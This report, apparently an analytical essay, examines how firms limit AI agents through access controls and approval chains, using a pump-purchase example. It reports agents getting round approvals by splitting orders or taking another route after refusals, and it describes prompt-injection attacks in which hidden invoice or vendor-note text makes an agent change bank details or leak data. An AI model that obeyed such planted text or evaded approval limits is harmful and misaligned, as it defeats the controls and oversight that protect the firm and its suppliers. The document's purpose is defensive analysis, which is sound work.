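State and city rules add to the pressure. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. A log is useful for such an audit because it shows how often the tool selects people from each group, but equal selection rates don't show that the tool picked the right people within each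 group.

These laws discourage employers from delegating authority to agents mainly by changing who bears the loss from a wrong rejection. Without them, nearly all of it falls on the applicant. Discrimination claims shift part of it to the employer, and perhaps to the vendor, while audits and human oversight make the agent more expensive to run. Better records reduce some of these costs, but they can also increase an employer's legal risk by giving plaintiffs more evidence.

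The laws are less effective at limiting an agent's influence. If an agent ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 100, the agent has in practice rejected the other 900, even though a person formally made every decision.

### The case for delegating more

Human screeners set a low standard for fairness. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to large US companies, in which White names received 1.6 percentage points more callbacks than otherwise comparable Black names. That gap is only roughly comparable with their own results, because callback rates differ between the two settings. Still, an employer can test models on thousands of paired applications before using one and choose a model with no measurable gap, which it can't do with recruiters.

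Letting people overrule a system may not improve hiring either. Roy and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and colleagues (2018), who found that when managers made exceptions to a job test's recommendations, the people they hired tended to leave sooner. This evidence is limited because the research also lacks outcomes for rejected applicants.

An agent is also much faster. At five minutes per application, a recruiter needs 83 hours to read 1,000 of them, and may skim the last few hundred or never open them. An agent can read every application in full and reply the same day. But because it is consistent, a flaw in widely used software could cause the same person to be rejected by one employer after another, whereas a prejudiced recruiter affects only one employer's applicants. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

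An employer could let the agent invite applicants to interview on its own but require a person to confirm each rejection. A mistaken invitation wastes an hour and is discovered at the interview, whereas a mistaken rejection stays hidden. But this would save little work. If the agent invited 150 people, recruiters would still spend 71 of the original 83 hours reading the other 850 applications. Most of the savings come from rejecting people without a recruiter reading their applications, and the employer has no way to check those rejections.

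## What access controls do and do not limit

An employer that can't check an agent's rejections can at least prevent the agent from rejecting anyone by denying its account permission to close a job application. Access controls set such limits in advance, so nobody has to judge each case. But part of the protection they give depends on facts about employees that aren't true of agents.

### Roles in the pump purchase

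Business software commonly uses role-based access control, in which an administrator defines roles, attaches permissions to each, and assigns the roles to accounts. When the warehouse clerk records the delivery of the 40 pumps, the program looks up the roles assigned to the account warehouse07, finds one that permits recording deliveries, and accepts the entry. If the same account tried to release the payment, the program would find no role with that permission and reject the request.

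| Role | Account | Permissions | Roles the same account may not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | buyer02 | Create and change orders | Warehouse clerk, finance manager |
| Warehouse clerk | warehouse07 | Record deliveries | Buyer, payables clerk |
| Payables clerk | payables03 | Enter invoices, accept price differences | Warehouse clerk, records clerk, finance manager |
| Records clerk | records01 | Add suppliers, change bank details | Payables clerk, finance manager |
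| Finance manager | finance01 | Release payments | Buyer, payables clerk, records clerk |

The last column gives segregation of duties as a rule that software can enforce. If an administrator tries to add the warehouse role to payables03, the program rejects the change. A firm with few staff might choose a looser rule that lets one person hold both roles but not use both on the same order. Under either rule, the program checks each account separately, so the rule works only if each person has one account and nobody else uses it.

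### A limit that does not depend on the model

If the firm gives an agent its own account with the payables clerk's role, the accounting program will block any attempt by the agent to release a payment, whatever its language model outputs. An instruction not to release payments is much weaker, because the model may misread it or follow a document that contradicts it. For this reason, *Overlaying Governance* argues for building limits into the system instead of relying on how the model behaves.

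Access controls limit an agent only on the routes that the firm has closed. NIST's August 2026 blog post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*, warned that even an agent with strictly limited rights may gain more by exploiting a software flaw or using an orphaned credential it finds. A password left in a shared file after a project ended would be enough. A firm therefore has to remove old credentials before it can rely on the roles in the table.

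Access control also lets a firm stop an agent quickly, since the program refuses every request from a disabled account. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, that how much this prevents depends on how far an action has got. Disabling the account does not cancel a payment the agent has already told the bank to make, delete a contract it has copied into its own files, or recall a letter it has sent to the supplier. If the connection failed before the bank replied, the firm doesn't know whether the payment went through and has to ask the bank before anyone tries again.

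Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends extending the access systems a firm already has, which saves a lot of work. An employee's assistant could then inherit her rights to read documents without anyone rewriting the policy. This favours departments with well-maintained access roles. If contracts sit in a shared folder that everyone can open, the assistant has hardly any rules to inherit.

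### Three ways to give an agent access

An agent can work under an employee's login, under a service account that several programs share, or under an identity of its own with a temporary credential. The same invoice entry looks different in each case:

| | Employee's login | Shared service account | Own identity, delegated credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the accounting program sees | payables03 | svc-finance | Agent 12, acting for payables03 |
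| Who appears responsible | The clerk, even for actions she never saw | Nobody in particular, or the IT department | The clerk who delegated the task, with the agent as the one that acted |
| What the agent can reach | Everything the clerk can | Everything that any of the programs needs | What one task needs |
| How to withdraw access | Change the clerk's password | Change the shared key, which interrupts the other programs | Revoke the credential or let it expire |

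Letting an agent use an employee's login is the easiest way to give it access, and NIST reports that the practice has quickly become common. It undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that a person can't credibly deny an action she took. A clerk who accepted a false invoice could blame the agent, or she could be blamed for one the agent accepted without her seeing it.

A service account at least separates the agent's actions from those of staff. But programs often log in to such accounts with a fixed key, and NIST notes that a key does not prove identity, because any person or program holding it can use it. Developers also tend to leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If four programs share the account svc-finance and one of them changes a supplier's address, the log entry does not show which program made the change.

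With a delegated credential, the process takes a few more steps:

1. The clerk logs in and asks the agent to resolve the price difference on order 45127.
2. An authorisation server, the program that issues credentials, checks that the clerk may do this and that the agent may do it for her.
3. The server issues a token, a signed digital pass that names the clerk, the agent, the permitted actions and an expiry time, perhaps 15 minutes later.
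4. The agent sends the token with each request, and the accounting program checks the signature, the expiry time and the permitted actions before it does anything.

Much of the technology for limiting access already exists. OAuth 2.0, an established standard, lets people connect one application to another with a token instead of a password. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token specify what it permits, so it could cover one order up to a set amount instead of invoices in general. Another extension, DPoP, ties a token to the program that received it, so a thief who copies the token can't use it. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on keeping tokens away from attackers.

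*Overlaying Governance* notes that the contents of an OAuth token stay fixed once the server issues it. If the firm lowers the clerk's authority at noon, a token issued at 11:55 still carries the old permission until it expires. The paper proposes rechecking the delegation at each request, along with conditions such as whether the employee's email agent is inside the company network.

Firms also can't yet assume that their software supports all this. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained results from access systems that are still maturing. NIST's concept paper on agent identity drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists questions the concept paper left open, including whether an agent's identity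 should last only for one task. A short-lived identity would be less useful to a thief, but a lasting one would let a firm compare an agent's behaviour from month to month.

A more basic problem is that some older accounting programs accept only a user name and password. A firm can add a connector that checks the agent's token and then logs in to the program with a service account. That login identifies only svc-finance, not the clerk, and doesn't include the 15-minute limit or the restriction to a single order. Those limits hold only if the connector enforces them.

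### Permissions wider than the task

An agent has to read four documents and write one entry to resolve the €420 difference, but the payables clerk's role covers every invoice from every supplier. Such broad access is tolerable for a clerk, who can open only so many files in a day and has no reason to open most of them. An agent with the same role could read the whole year's invoices overnight. NIST warns that agents with broad access may try several routes to a goal and use data or tools that nobody expected them to use. Employees' roles also tend to grow because people who change jobs often keep their old rights, and an agent that inherits such a role gets all of those rights.

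An obvious response is to watch which permissions the agent uses and remove the rest. Zhou and Zhang show why this may leave too many. The agent could settle the pump question by reading the contract, or it could send five years of the supplier's prices to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan is necessary for that plan, though not for the task. They suggest comparing plans before granting anything. If A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs and G is the set the agent already has, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

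A(π) ⊆ G

and should ask for more only if it finds none. Someone still has to define "well enough". Plans can also be hard to rank, for instance if one exposes salaries to a colleague and the other exposes prices to an outside company.

A permission also covers a function regardless of the reason for using it. An agent allowed to email suppliers can request a corrected invoice or reveal the highest price the firm would pay. Even if a firm states the purpose correctly, that restriction may be lost later. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The written policy records both restrictions, but the credential that the system issues grants only a general permission to send mail. The mail server can then check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to anybody.

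Their condition for avoiding this is that the approved policy must allow every effect that the controls allow. To test this, a firm needs an up-to-date description of what each tool can do. If the vendor of an invoice-reading tool starts sending invoices to an outside service, the agent discloses the firm's prices even though nobody has changed its permissions.

An agent can make the right decision without having the authority to act on it. In *CAGE-1*, a proposed scheme for evaluating agents in companies, Sure (2026) mentions a procurement agent that identifies the right supplier but acts under the wrong delegation. If the goods arrived at a fair price, the firm might not notice the problem until the same agent placed an order that somebody regretted.

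### One agent in several departments

Suppose the purchasing department connects an agent in January and lets it create orders. In March the warehouse asks to have the same agent enter deliveries from the drivers' notes, and in June accounts payable lets it enter invoices. Each manager approves a sensible request for their own department, but nobody approves the agent's combined access. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) describes the extreme case, an agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, which gives one identity duties that financial controls have kept separate for decades.

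An agent that handles the order, the delivery note and the invoice can do harm even if it is honest. If it reads a ten-pack of pumps as a single pump when it creates the order, it will probably make the same mistake with the other two documents. All three will then agree on the wrong quantity, so the three-way match won't catch the error.

The firm's software may also fail to detect that an agent holds a forbidden combination of roles. If the agent works under three employees' logins and each account has one permitted role, a check of each account finds no violation. The firm has to compare the agent's rights across all its accounts, which is a practical reason to give the agent its own identity.

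Three separate agents, each with one role, would formally restore the rule, and a thief who stole one agent's credential could no longer complete a purchase. But the agents may not be as independent as three employees. If a clerk misses 10% of false invoices and a second reviewer independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both. If two agents run on the same model with similar instructions, they may miss the same invoices, and up to 10% get through. Such agents could defeat segregation of duties without the collusion that employees would need. Using different models would help somewhat, but having a clerk count the pumps would help more.

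### Agents that pass on work

One agent may also hand part of a task to another. The payables agent might ask the legal department's agent for the agreed price of a pump, and ask a third agent to enter the correction. At each step, the receiving system has to identify on whose behalf the request is made and which rights go with it.

The usual principle is that authority should narrow at every hand-off. The clerk may handle all invoices, her agent may handle only order 45127, and the next agent may only read the contract for that order. Some systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey use tokens that any holder can restrict further but nobody can widen. OAuth was not made for such chains, and *Overlaying Governance* notes that supporting them would take several nested tokens. A newer specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the details of the original authorisation along the chain.

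Narrowing each agent's rights does not limit what the agents do together. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two others, each of which may buy one. Neither exceeds its limit, but the user gets two items. Under the plant manager's €10,000 limit, two agents could each order the 40 pumps for €8,400, and the firm would owe €16,800. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record of the limit, and each must reserve the cost of its order before placing it. Checking the remaining amount and reserving the cost must be a single step, or both agents may see €10,000 available before either makes a reservation.

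Repeated attempts can break a limit in the same way. If an order gets no reply, the agent may send it again even though the supplier's system accepted the first one. Conventional software attaches an identifier to each order so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. But an agent may change its approach and send two orders for 20 pumps, which look like new purchases because they have new identifiers.

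Withdrawing authority also becomes harder. If the clerk leaves the firm, the authority she delegated should end along the whole chain, but the legal department's agent may still be serving other people. One proposal in the survey is to record who delegated to whom and let a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one valid chain of delegation still leads to it.

### The confused deputy

The legal department's agent can read every contract in the firm, including some that the payables clerk isn't allowed to see. If it uses its own access rights to answer a question from the clerk's agent, she could learn the terms of one of those contracts. This breaks no access rule, because the legal department's agent was allowed to open the contract. Norm Hardy named this the "confused deputy" problem in 1988. A deputy is a program that has its own authority and acts on requests from others, and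 it is confused when it uses that authority for someone who doesn't have it.

Access control can't easily detect this because it checks the account making the request, which is the deputy's. One remedy is for the deputy to act with the rights of whoever asked. The legal department's agent would then open a contract for the clerk only if she could open it herself. This works when the requester has an account and the deputy detects that a request has been made.

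Access controls do not necessarily keep outsiders' text from reaching an agent. A pump supplier may have no account in the firm's accounting program, but an agent that does have one reads the supplier's invoices. This makes prompt injection possible, because the language model receives the agent's instructions and the documents together, as text. The supplier's invoice might contain an instruction to replace the bank account on file, formatted so that people don't see it. If the agent complies, the access checks still pass, because its identity is genuine, its token is valid, and its role permits the change. Enterprise Security Tech reports that joint guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies describes such an outcome, in which a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments or changes contracts and still looks legitimate in the logs.

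A clerk can fall for a false letter too, but she knows an invoice comes from a supplier, not her manager. Zhou and Zhang argue that software needs an equivalent of this knowledge. In their terms, a source may supply evidence without having the authority to approve anything. An invoice can establish what the supplier is charging, but not that the buyer agreed to the price. Restricting the answer to "yes" or "no" doesn't solve this, because a single "yes" on whether the buyer agreed would release the €420.

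Several systems in the survey try to enforce the distinction. ToolFence checks where the sensitive values in a command come from, so a firm could require that the account number in a payment come from its own supplier records and never from an invoice. CaMeL separates planning from document processing. The agent would decide to compare the price with the contract before it read the invoice, so text in the invoice could supply a number but not add a step. A fixed plan also makes the agent less flexible. If a letter contained a good reason to change the plan, such as news that ten of the pumps will arrive a week late, the agent would have to pass the case to a person.

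### Narrower rights and their costs

A firm can reduce these risks by granting permissions for one task at a time, by limiting amounts and recipients, and by checking for forbidden combinations across all its agents. The measures prevent different failures:

| Failure | Permission for one task | Limits on amount and recipient | Conflict check across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text asks for new bank details | Prevents it if the task excludes supplier records | Blocks payment to an account not on the approved list | Prevents payment by the agent that changed the details |
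| Two agents each order 40 pumps | Little effect | Prevents it if the agents share one limit | No effect |
| One agent creates the order, delivery receipt and invoice entry | Little effect if it receives a permission for each | Caps the loss | Prevents it |
| Agent accepts a false reason for the €420 difference | No effect | Caps the loss | No effect |

In the last case the agent does only what the firm permits, but its judgement is wrong. Access control can't correct that judgement, though it can limit the damage. If the agent may accept differences of up to €500 per invoice and the supplier sends 12 invoices a year, false reasons could cost the firm up to €6,000 annually. If the supplier noticed the limit and split its bills into 50 invoices, the loss could reach €25,000. A second limit, on the total the agent may accept from one supplier in a year, would cap the loss however many invoices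 the supplier sent.

For ordinary invoices, software can easily issue a single-task permission whenever an invoice arrives for a known order. Exceptions are harder because it is often unclear which documents the agent needs until it has read some of them. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permission in stages, so that the agent first explores with limited read access and then receives a narrow right to act. But if an agent keeps asking for access, people can get used to clicking "allow" without reading, which is a general weakness of human approval.

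Limits on amounts and recipients take less work to set up, because accounting programs already have them for staff. But they delay legitimate work, since a new supplier has to wait until someone adds its account to the approved list, and a person has to handle every difference above the limit. The list also needs protection, because an agent that could add accounts to it would in effect have no limit on recipients.

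*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the same six agencies, advises organisations to introduce agents gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate summarises the advice as limiting agents to low-risk tasks under strict privilege controls. Limiting agents to such tasks may be cheaper for a firm that can't afford to build narrower permissions. An agent that can only read and draft needs far fewer safeguards against misuse of its access rights, although it can still disclose what it reads.

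Conflict checks across agents take the most organisation. The firm needs a list of every agent, what it can do in each system and who is responsible for it. The purchasing and accounting programs may have different administrators and different names for the same role, and an agent that an employee connected with her own login won't be on the list. Some checks have to happen while the agents work. One system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, Bounded Agents, keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions, but its guarantee assumes it decides on requests one at a time. If the purchasing and accounting programs each decided separately, one could let an agent add a supplier while the other let the same agent pay it.

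## What approval chains do and do not catch

Access controls can keep an agent from accepting a price difference above €500, but somebody still has to decide how to handle it. Firms usually send such cases to an approval chain. This works if the right cases reach the approver, she notices what is wrong with them, and the software carries out her decision. Agents make all of this harder because they can produce requests much faster than people can read them.

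### From trigger to effect

An approval chain starts with a trigger, usually an amount or a type of transaction. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposed system for applying company policies to AI, gives the example of an order for 1,500,000 in a firm where the finance director must approve anything above 1,000,000. The software compares the two numbers, suspends the workflow and waits for the director. A trigger based on type ignores the amount and can, for example, send every change of bank details to a person.

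An approval chain gives the firm a named person who answers for the decision. If the plant manager approves 40 pumps that nobody needed, the auditor knows whom to ask, so the manager has a reason to check the order before approving it. The chain also requires approval before steps that are hard to undo. Refusing the order is easy on the day of the request, but once the pumps are in the warehouse, the firm has to persuade the supplier to take them back.

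### What the approver sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that looks harmless to an approver. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is ordinary. The approver cannot see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

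They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six safe and six unsafe requests. Some of the requests concerned purchasing.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
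| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it is less certain. With 20 people per screen, the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point drop in the rate of unsafe approvals to a 4-point rise. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each of the two fuller screens.

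An approver may also get a file from which earlier summaries have left out important facts. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance application that contains five warning signs. Three agents summarise it in turn, each accurately. One of them keeps the amount of an earlier loss, $180,000, but drops the remark that the loss is under investigation. The underwriter receives only one of the five warning signs and approves the application. Reading more carefully would not have helped, because the summary no longer contained the other facts. In the pump case, an agent might report that "the supplier confirmed the new price", which is true but leaves out that nobody at the firm ever agreed to it. The approval screen should therefore link directly to the contract and the letter.

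### Six hundred requests a day

Suppose a payables department receives 600 requests a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, or five hours in total. If 1% of the requests are faulty and the reviewer catches 70% of those, about two faults a day get through. The table shows results for other volumes and levels of attention.

| Situation | Requests | Time for each | Total time | Faulty | Share caught | Faults that pass |
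|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 30 s | 5 h | 6 | 70% | 1.8 |
| Double the volume and the staff time | 1,200 | 30 s | 10 h | 12 | 70% | 3.6 |
| Double the volume, same staff time | 1,200 | 15 s | 5 h | 12 | 45% | 6.6 |
| Reviewer clicks through | 600 | 5 s | 50 min | 6 | 14% | 5.2 |

The 45% in the third row comes from Hossain and colleagues' shortest screen, where people took about 16 seconds. They also had less information, so haste alone may have a smaller effect. But the row shows why an agent that doubles the number of requests can more than triple the number of missed faults if the department doesn't hire anyone.

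The 70% in the first row is a plausible figure for rare faults. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern among radiologists and airport screeners, but also several studies in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Approvers seldom learn this, so the effect may be weaker in an accounts department.

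A much lower catch rate is also possible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Once per session, the researchers replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, which is the rate in the last row of the table. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas a payables clerk knows her suppliers and may have to explain a bad payment. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, the lower rate later in a session may be relevant to approval chains, because a reviewer with 600 requests a day passes 50 before 9:30 a.m.

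Reviewers also refuse legitimate requests. Hossain and colleagues' participants refused 14% of them even with the best screen. At that rate, a department with 594 legitimate requests a day would refuse 84 of them to catch four or five bad ones. Reviewers would probably refuse fewer requests if they knew that bad ones were rare, but they would then catch fewer bad ones too.

A firm can measure its catch rate by adding known faulty invoices to the queue, provided the accounting program can't pay them. This may also keep reviewers alert. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets for some time afterwards.

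### Deferring to the agent

An agent usually attaches a recommendation to its request, such as "accept the €420 difference, since the supplier has raised its prices". The recommendation may lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

The size of automation bias varies widely between experiments. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice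 overturned a correct judgement in only about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent.

One difference is that the pathology experts made their own estimate before they saw the advice. Training and motivation may also matter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy switched to a wrong AI answer, compared with 9.0% of the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) observes that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from online workers with no stake in the task, and that the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work resembling their own. A payables clerk is closer to those experts than to the online workers, but few experts in such experiments have to make 600 decisions a day.

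The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when a correction took extra work. In approval chains, questioning a figure often takes more work than accepting it. The clerk can accept the €420 with one click, but has to telephone the buyer to question it. A firm could reduce this difference by making the clerk enter the price from the contract before the program shows the agent's recommendation. She would then have her own estimate, as the pathologists did, and approving would no longer be the quickest option.

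An approver's confidence is a poor sign of whether she has checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. People readily found defects that made a test fail, but when the tests passed despite a defect, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Many ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem. Better displays don't necessarily fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

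But AI can also improve review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether lawsuits met the legal requirements for a judgment against an absent defendant. Those with an AI assistant that cited passages from the file were 5.3 points more accurate and faster. Citations give reviewers something to check, when they would otherwise mostly be left to agree with the recommendation.

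### One order or two

Requests below the approval threshold skip review. Suppose an agent may order up to €5,000 without approval. An €8,400 order for 40 pumps goes to the plant manager, while two €4,200 orders for 20 pumps each go straight to the supplier. A limit per order measures what is at stake well only if each order meets a separate need.

An agent can evade approval without intending to. It may order 20 pumps now and 20 next week because the warehouse is short of space. It may also try smaller orders after a large one gets stuck. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several requests from an agent, which then carried on by another route.

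The standard remedy is to add up related orders. Kurady and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each is below the $100 limit per purchase, but together they exceed the daily limit of $250. Checking each purchase separately can't catch this, so a program has to add each new purchase to a running total and check that total against the limit. For the pumps, the program could add up everything the plant has ordered from the same supplier in the past 30 days. The second order would bring the total to €8,400, and the program would send that order to the manager.

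Deciding which orders to add together is difficult. If the supplier appears under two names, the program keeps two totals and neither reaches the limit. But a broad rule catches unrelated purchases. If the plant buys €1,500 of seals from the same supplier every week, the 30-day total passes €5,000 in the fourth week, and from then on every order goes to the manager. A firm might therefore set a higher limit for the month than for a single order, or add up only similar goods.

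US government rules define split purchases by what the buyer knew. The limit for small federal purchases, $15,000 since October 2025, applies to the "aggregate amount" of the purchase, according to GSA SmartPay's *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment*. The Army's guidance for purchase cards, *Split Purchases*, forbids intentionally breaking up a known requirement to stay below a limit. It allows a cardholder to buy goods for $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Wednesday if he didn't know about the second request when he placed the first order. To tell whether an agent had split a known requirement, a firm would need to have kept the original request and the agent's plan.

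Even a perfect running total would not stop every way around a limit. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) examined public purchasing in Colombia in *Discretion at the Margin*. Officials there can use a faster procedure for purchases below a certain value. They found 49,631 more purchases just under this limit than a smooth distribution would contain. Splitting larger purchases seems to explain little of the excess. Purchases just under the limit were no more likely than others to have a similar purchase by the same office within 45 days, although they were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier.

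Of the contracts that officials had kept just below the higher limit for open tenders, 46% ended above it through additions after the award. An AI agent may behave differently from these officials, but any program that checks an order only once has the same gap. An agent could order pumps for €4,900 and add €1,000 of fittings the next day. The program therefore has to repeat the check whenever the amount changes.

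### Whether the software follows the decision

Even an attentive approver has no effect if the software ignores her answer. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rejected work stops and whether approved work gets done. It separately examines the language model that chooses the next action, the framework that pauses and resumes the agent, and the workflow that connects a person's answer to its effect.

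| Layer | Test | Approved work left undone | Rejected work done anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100 retail cases for each of three models, each approved once and rejected once | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Framework | CrewAI, resuming after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Workflow | Public workflows built with the automation tool n8n | Excluded from the comparison | 4 of 59 |

The models were GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, and the cases involved tasks such as cancelling an order or changing an address. In one failure, a model cancelled the first of two orders, then asked again about the second, which the person had already approved. In another, a model confused the address in the customer's profile with the one on the order. One model stopped to disclose a price difference, which a customer might want, so not every unfinished case was a mistake. In 3,300 further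 runs with approval, 68 (about 2%) remained unfinished. The models never carried out a rejected action, but each was tested on only 100 rejections, so the true rate at which any one of them does so could still be as high as 3.7%.

The framework test kept the model's choices fixed, so any loss came from the software around it. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, saved the person's approval but in some arrangements didn't put the approved step back in the queue after the pause. The step then didn't run, although the order data and the approval were intact. When Deng and colleagues repaired the code that tracks unfinished steps, all 672 approved actions went through. The test repeated 42 retail tasks under conditions chosen to expose such faults, so the loss of exactly half doesn't mean that CrewAI users lose half their approvals.

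Another framework, Google's Agent Development Kit, carried out only one of two approved cancellations when both approvals arrived in a single reply, but carried out both when they arrived separately. In the Agno framework, a person approved a bank transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. A different payment then used up part of the balance, and the agent made the transfer anyway in all four such cases with each model. The same could happen with the pumps if the finance manager approved €8,820 on Monday, the supplier sent a credit note for €420 on Tuesday, and the full amount went out on Wednesday. Because an approval can become outdated, the software should check its conditions again just before acting.

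For the workflow test, Deng and colleagues replayed public n8n workflows with real services disconnected. They kept 59 in which approval worked and they could compare it with rejection. After a rejection, three of these still sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production or published a social media post, because no step checked the person's answer. A fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four workflows had an approval step visible in their diagrams.

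The sample of workflows was small and not random, and Deng and colleagues chose two of the three models for their low cost or speed. The rate of 4 in 59 is therefore weak evidence of how often companies' own systems fail. The results are better evidence of how approvals fail. A firm can easily copy the method by submitting the same test order twice, approving it once and rejecting it once, and then looking in the accounting program to see what happened. It should check the approval as carefully as the rejection, because if an approved cancellation never takes effect, 40 unwanted pumps are still on their way.

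### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving individual actions. In its study of agents' tool calls, Anthropic also examined sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.)

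Repeated approval may reflect fatigue or habit rather than trust. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging or exposing files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command without showing what it would do to the files.

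Anthropic later reported that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. This also suggests that many people approve by reflex. The 97% alone is weak evidence of this, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were faulty. The contrast with plans is more informative, although users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. People seem to engage more when they see a whole piece of work than when they see one command at a time.

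Anthropic favours a different explanation, that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions supports this, since people who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often and still leave 91% of turns alone. Not every interruption is a correction, either. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

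The data don't show which explanation is right, and both may apply to different users. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have changed the setting once they found it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. And users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay. A better test would introduce faults and measure whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments.

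Active monitoring also suits some tasks better than others. A programmer can watch an agent for half an hour and test the result before anyone uses it. An accountant could do much the same while an agent prepares the month-end close, because the entries can still be corrected. But a bank transfer takes seconds, so the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

### Choosing what to review

If nobody can read 600 requests a day carefully, the firm has to decide which ones deserve attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common scheme that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The software blocks some, lets harmless ones through, and sends the rest to a person.

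Suppose 100 of the 600 requests are risky and contain four of the day's six faults. Each of those four would cost €5,000, and the other two would cost €50 each. If the reviewer spent the five hours on only the risky requests, each would get three minutes, and the reviewer might catch 90% of the faults in them. More faults would get through than before, 2.4 a day instead of 1.8, but the expected loss would fall from about €6,000 to €2,100. However, if the software sorted one of the four serious faults into the harmless requests, the expected loss would rise to €6,600, and the firm would have done better to review everything.

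Fewer approval requests also don't guarantee closer attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do alone and what it had to ask about. They saw fewer requests for actions beyond the task than other participants did, but approved more of them. The agent carried out 148 such actions under these rules, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

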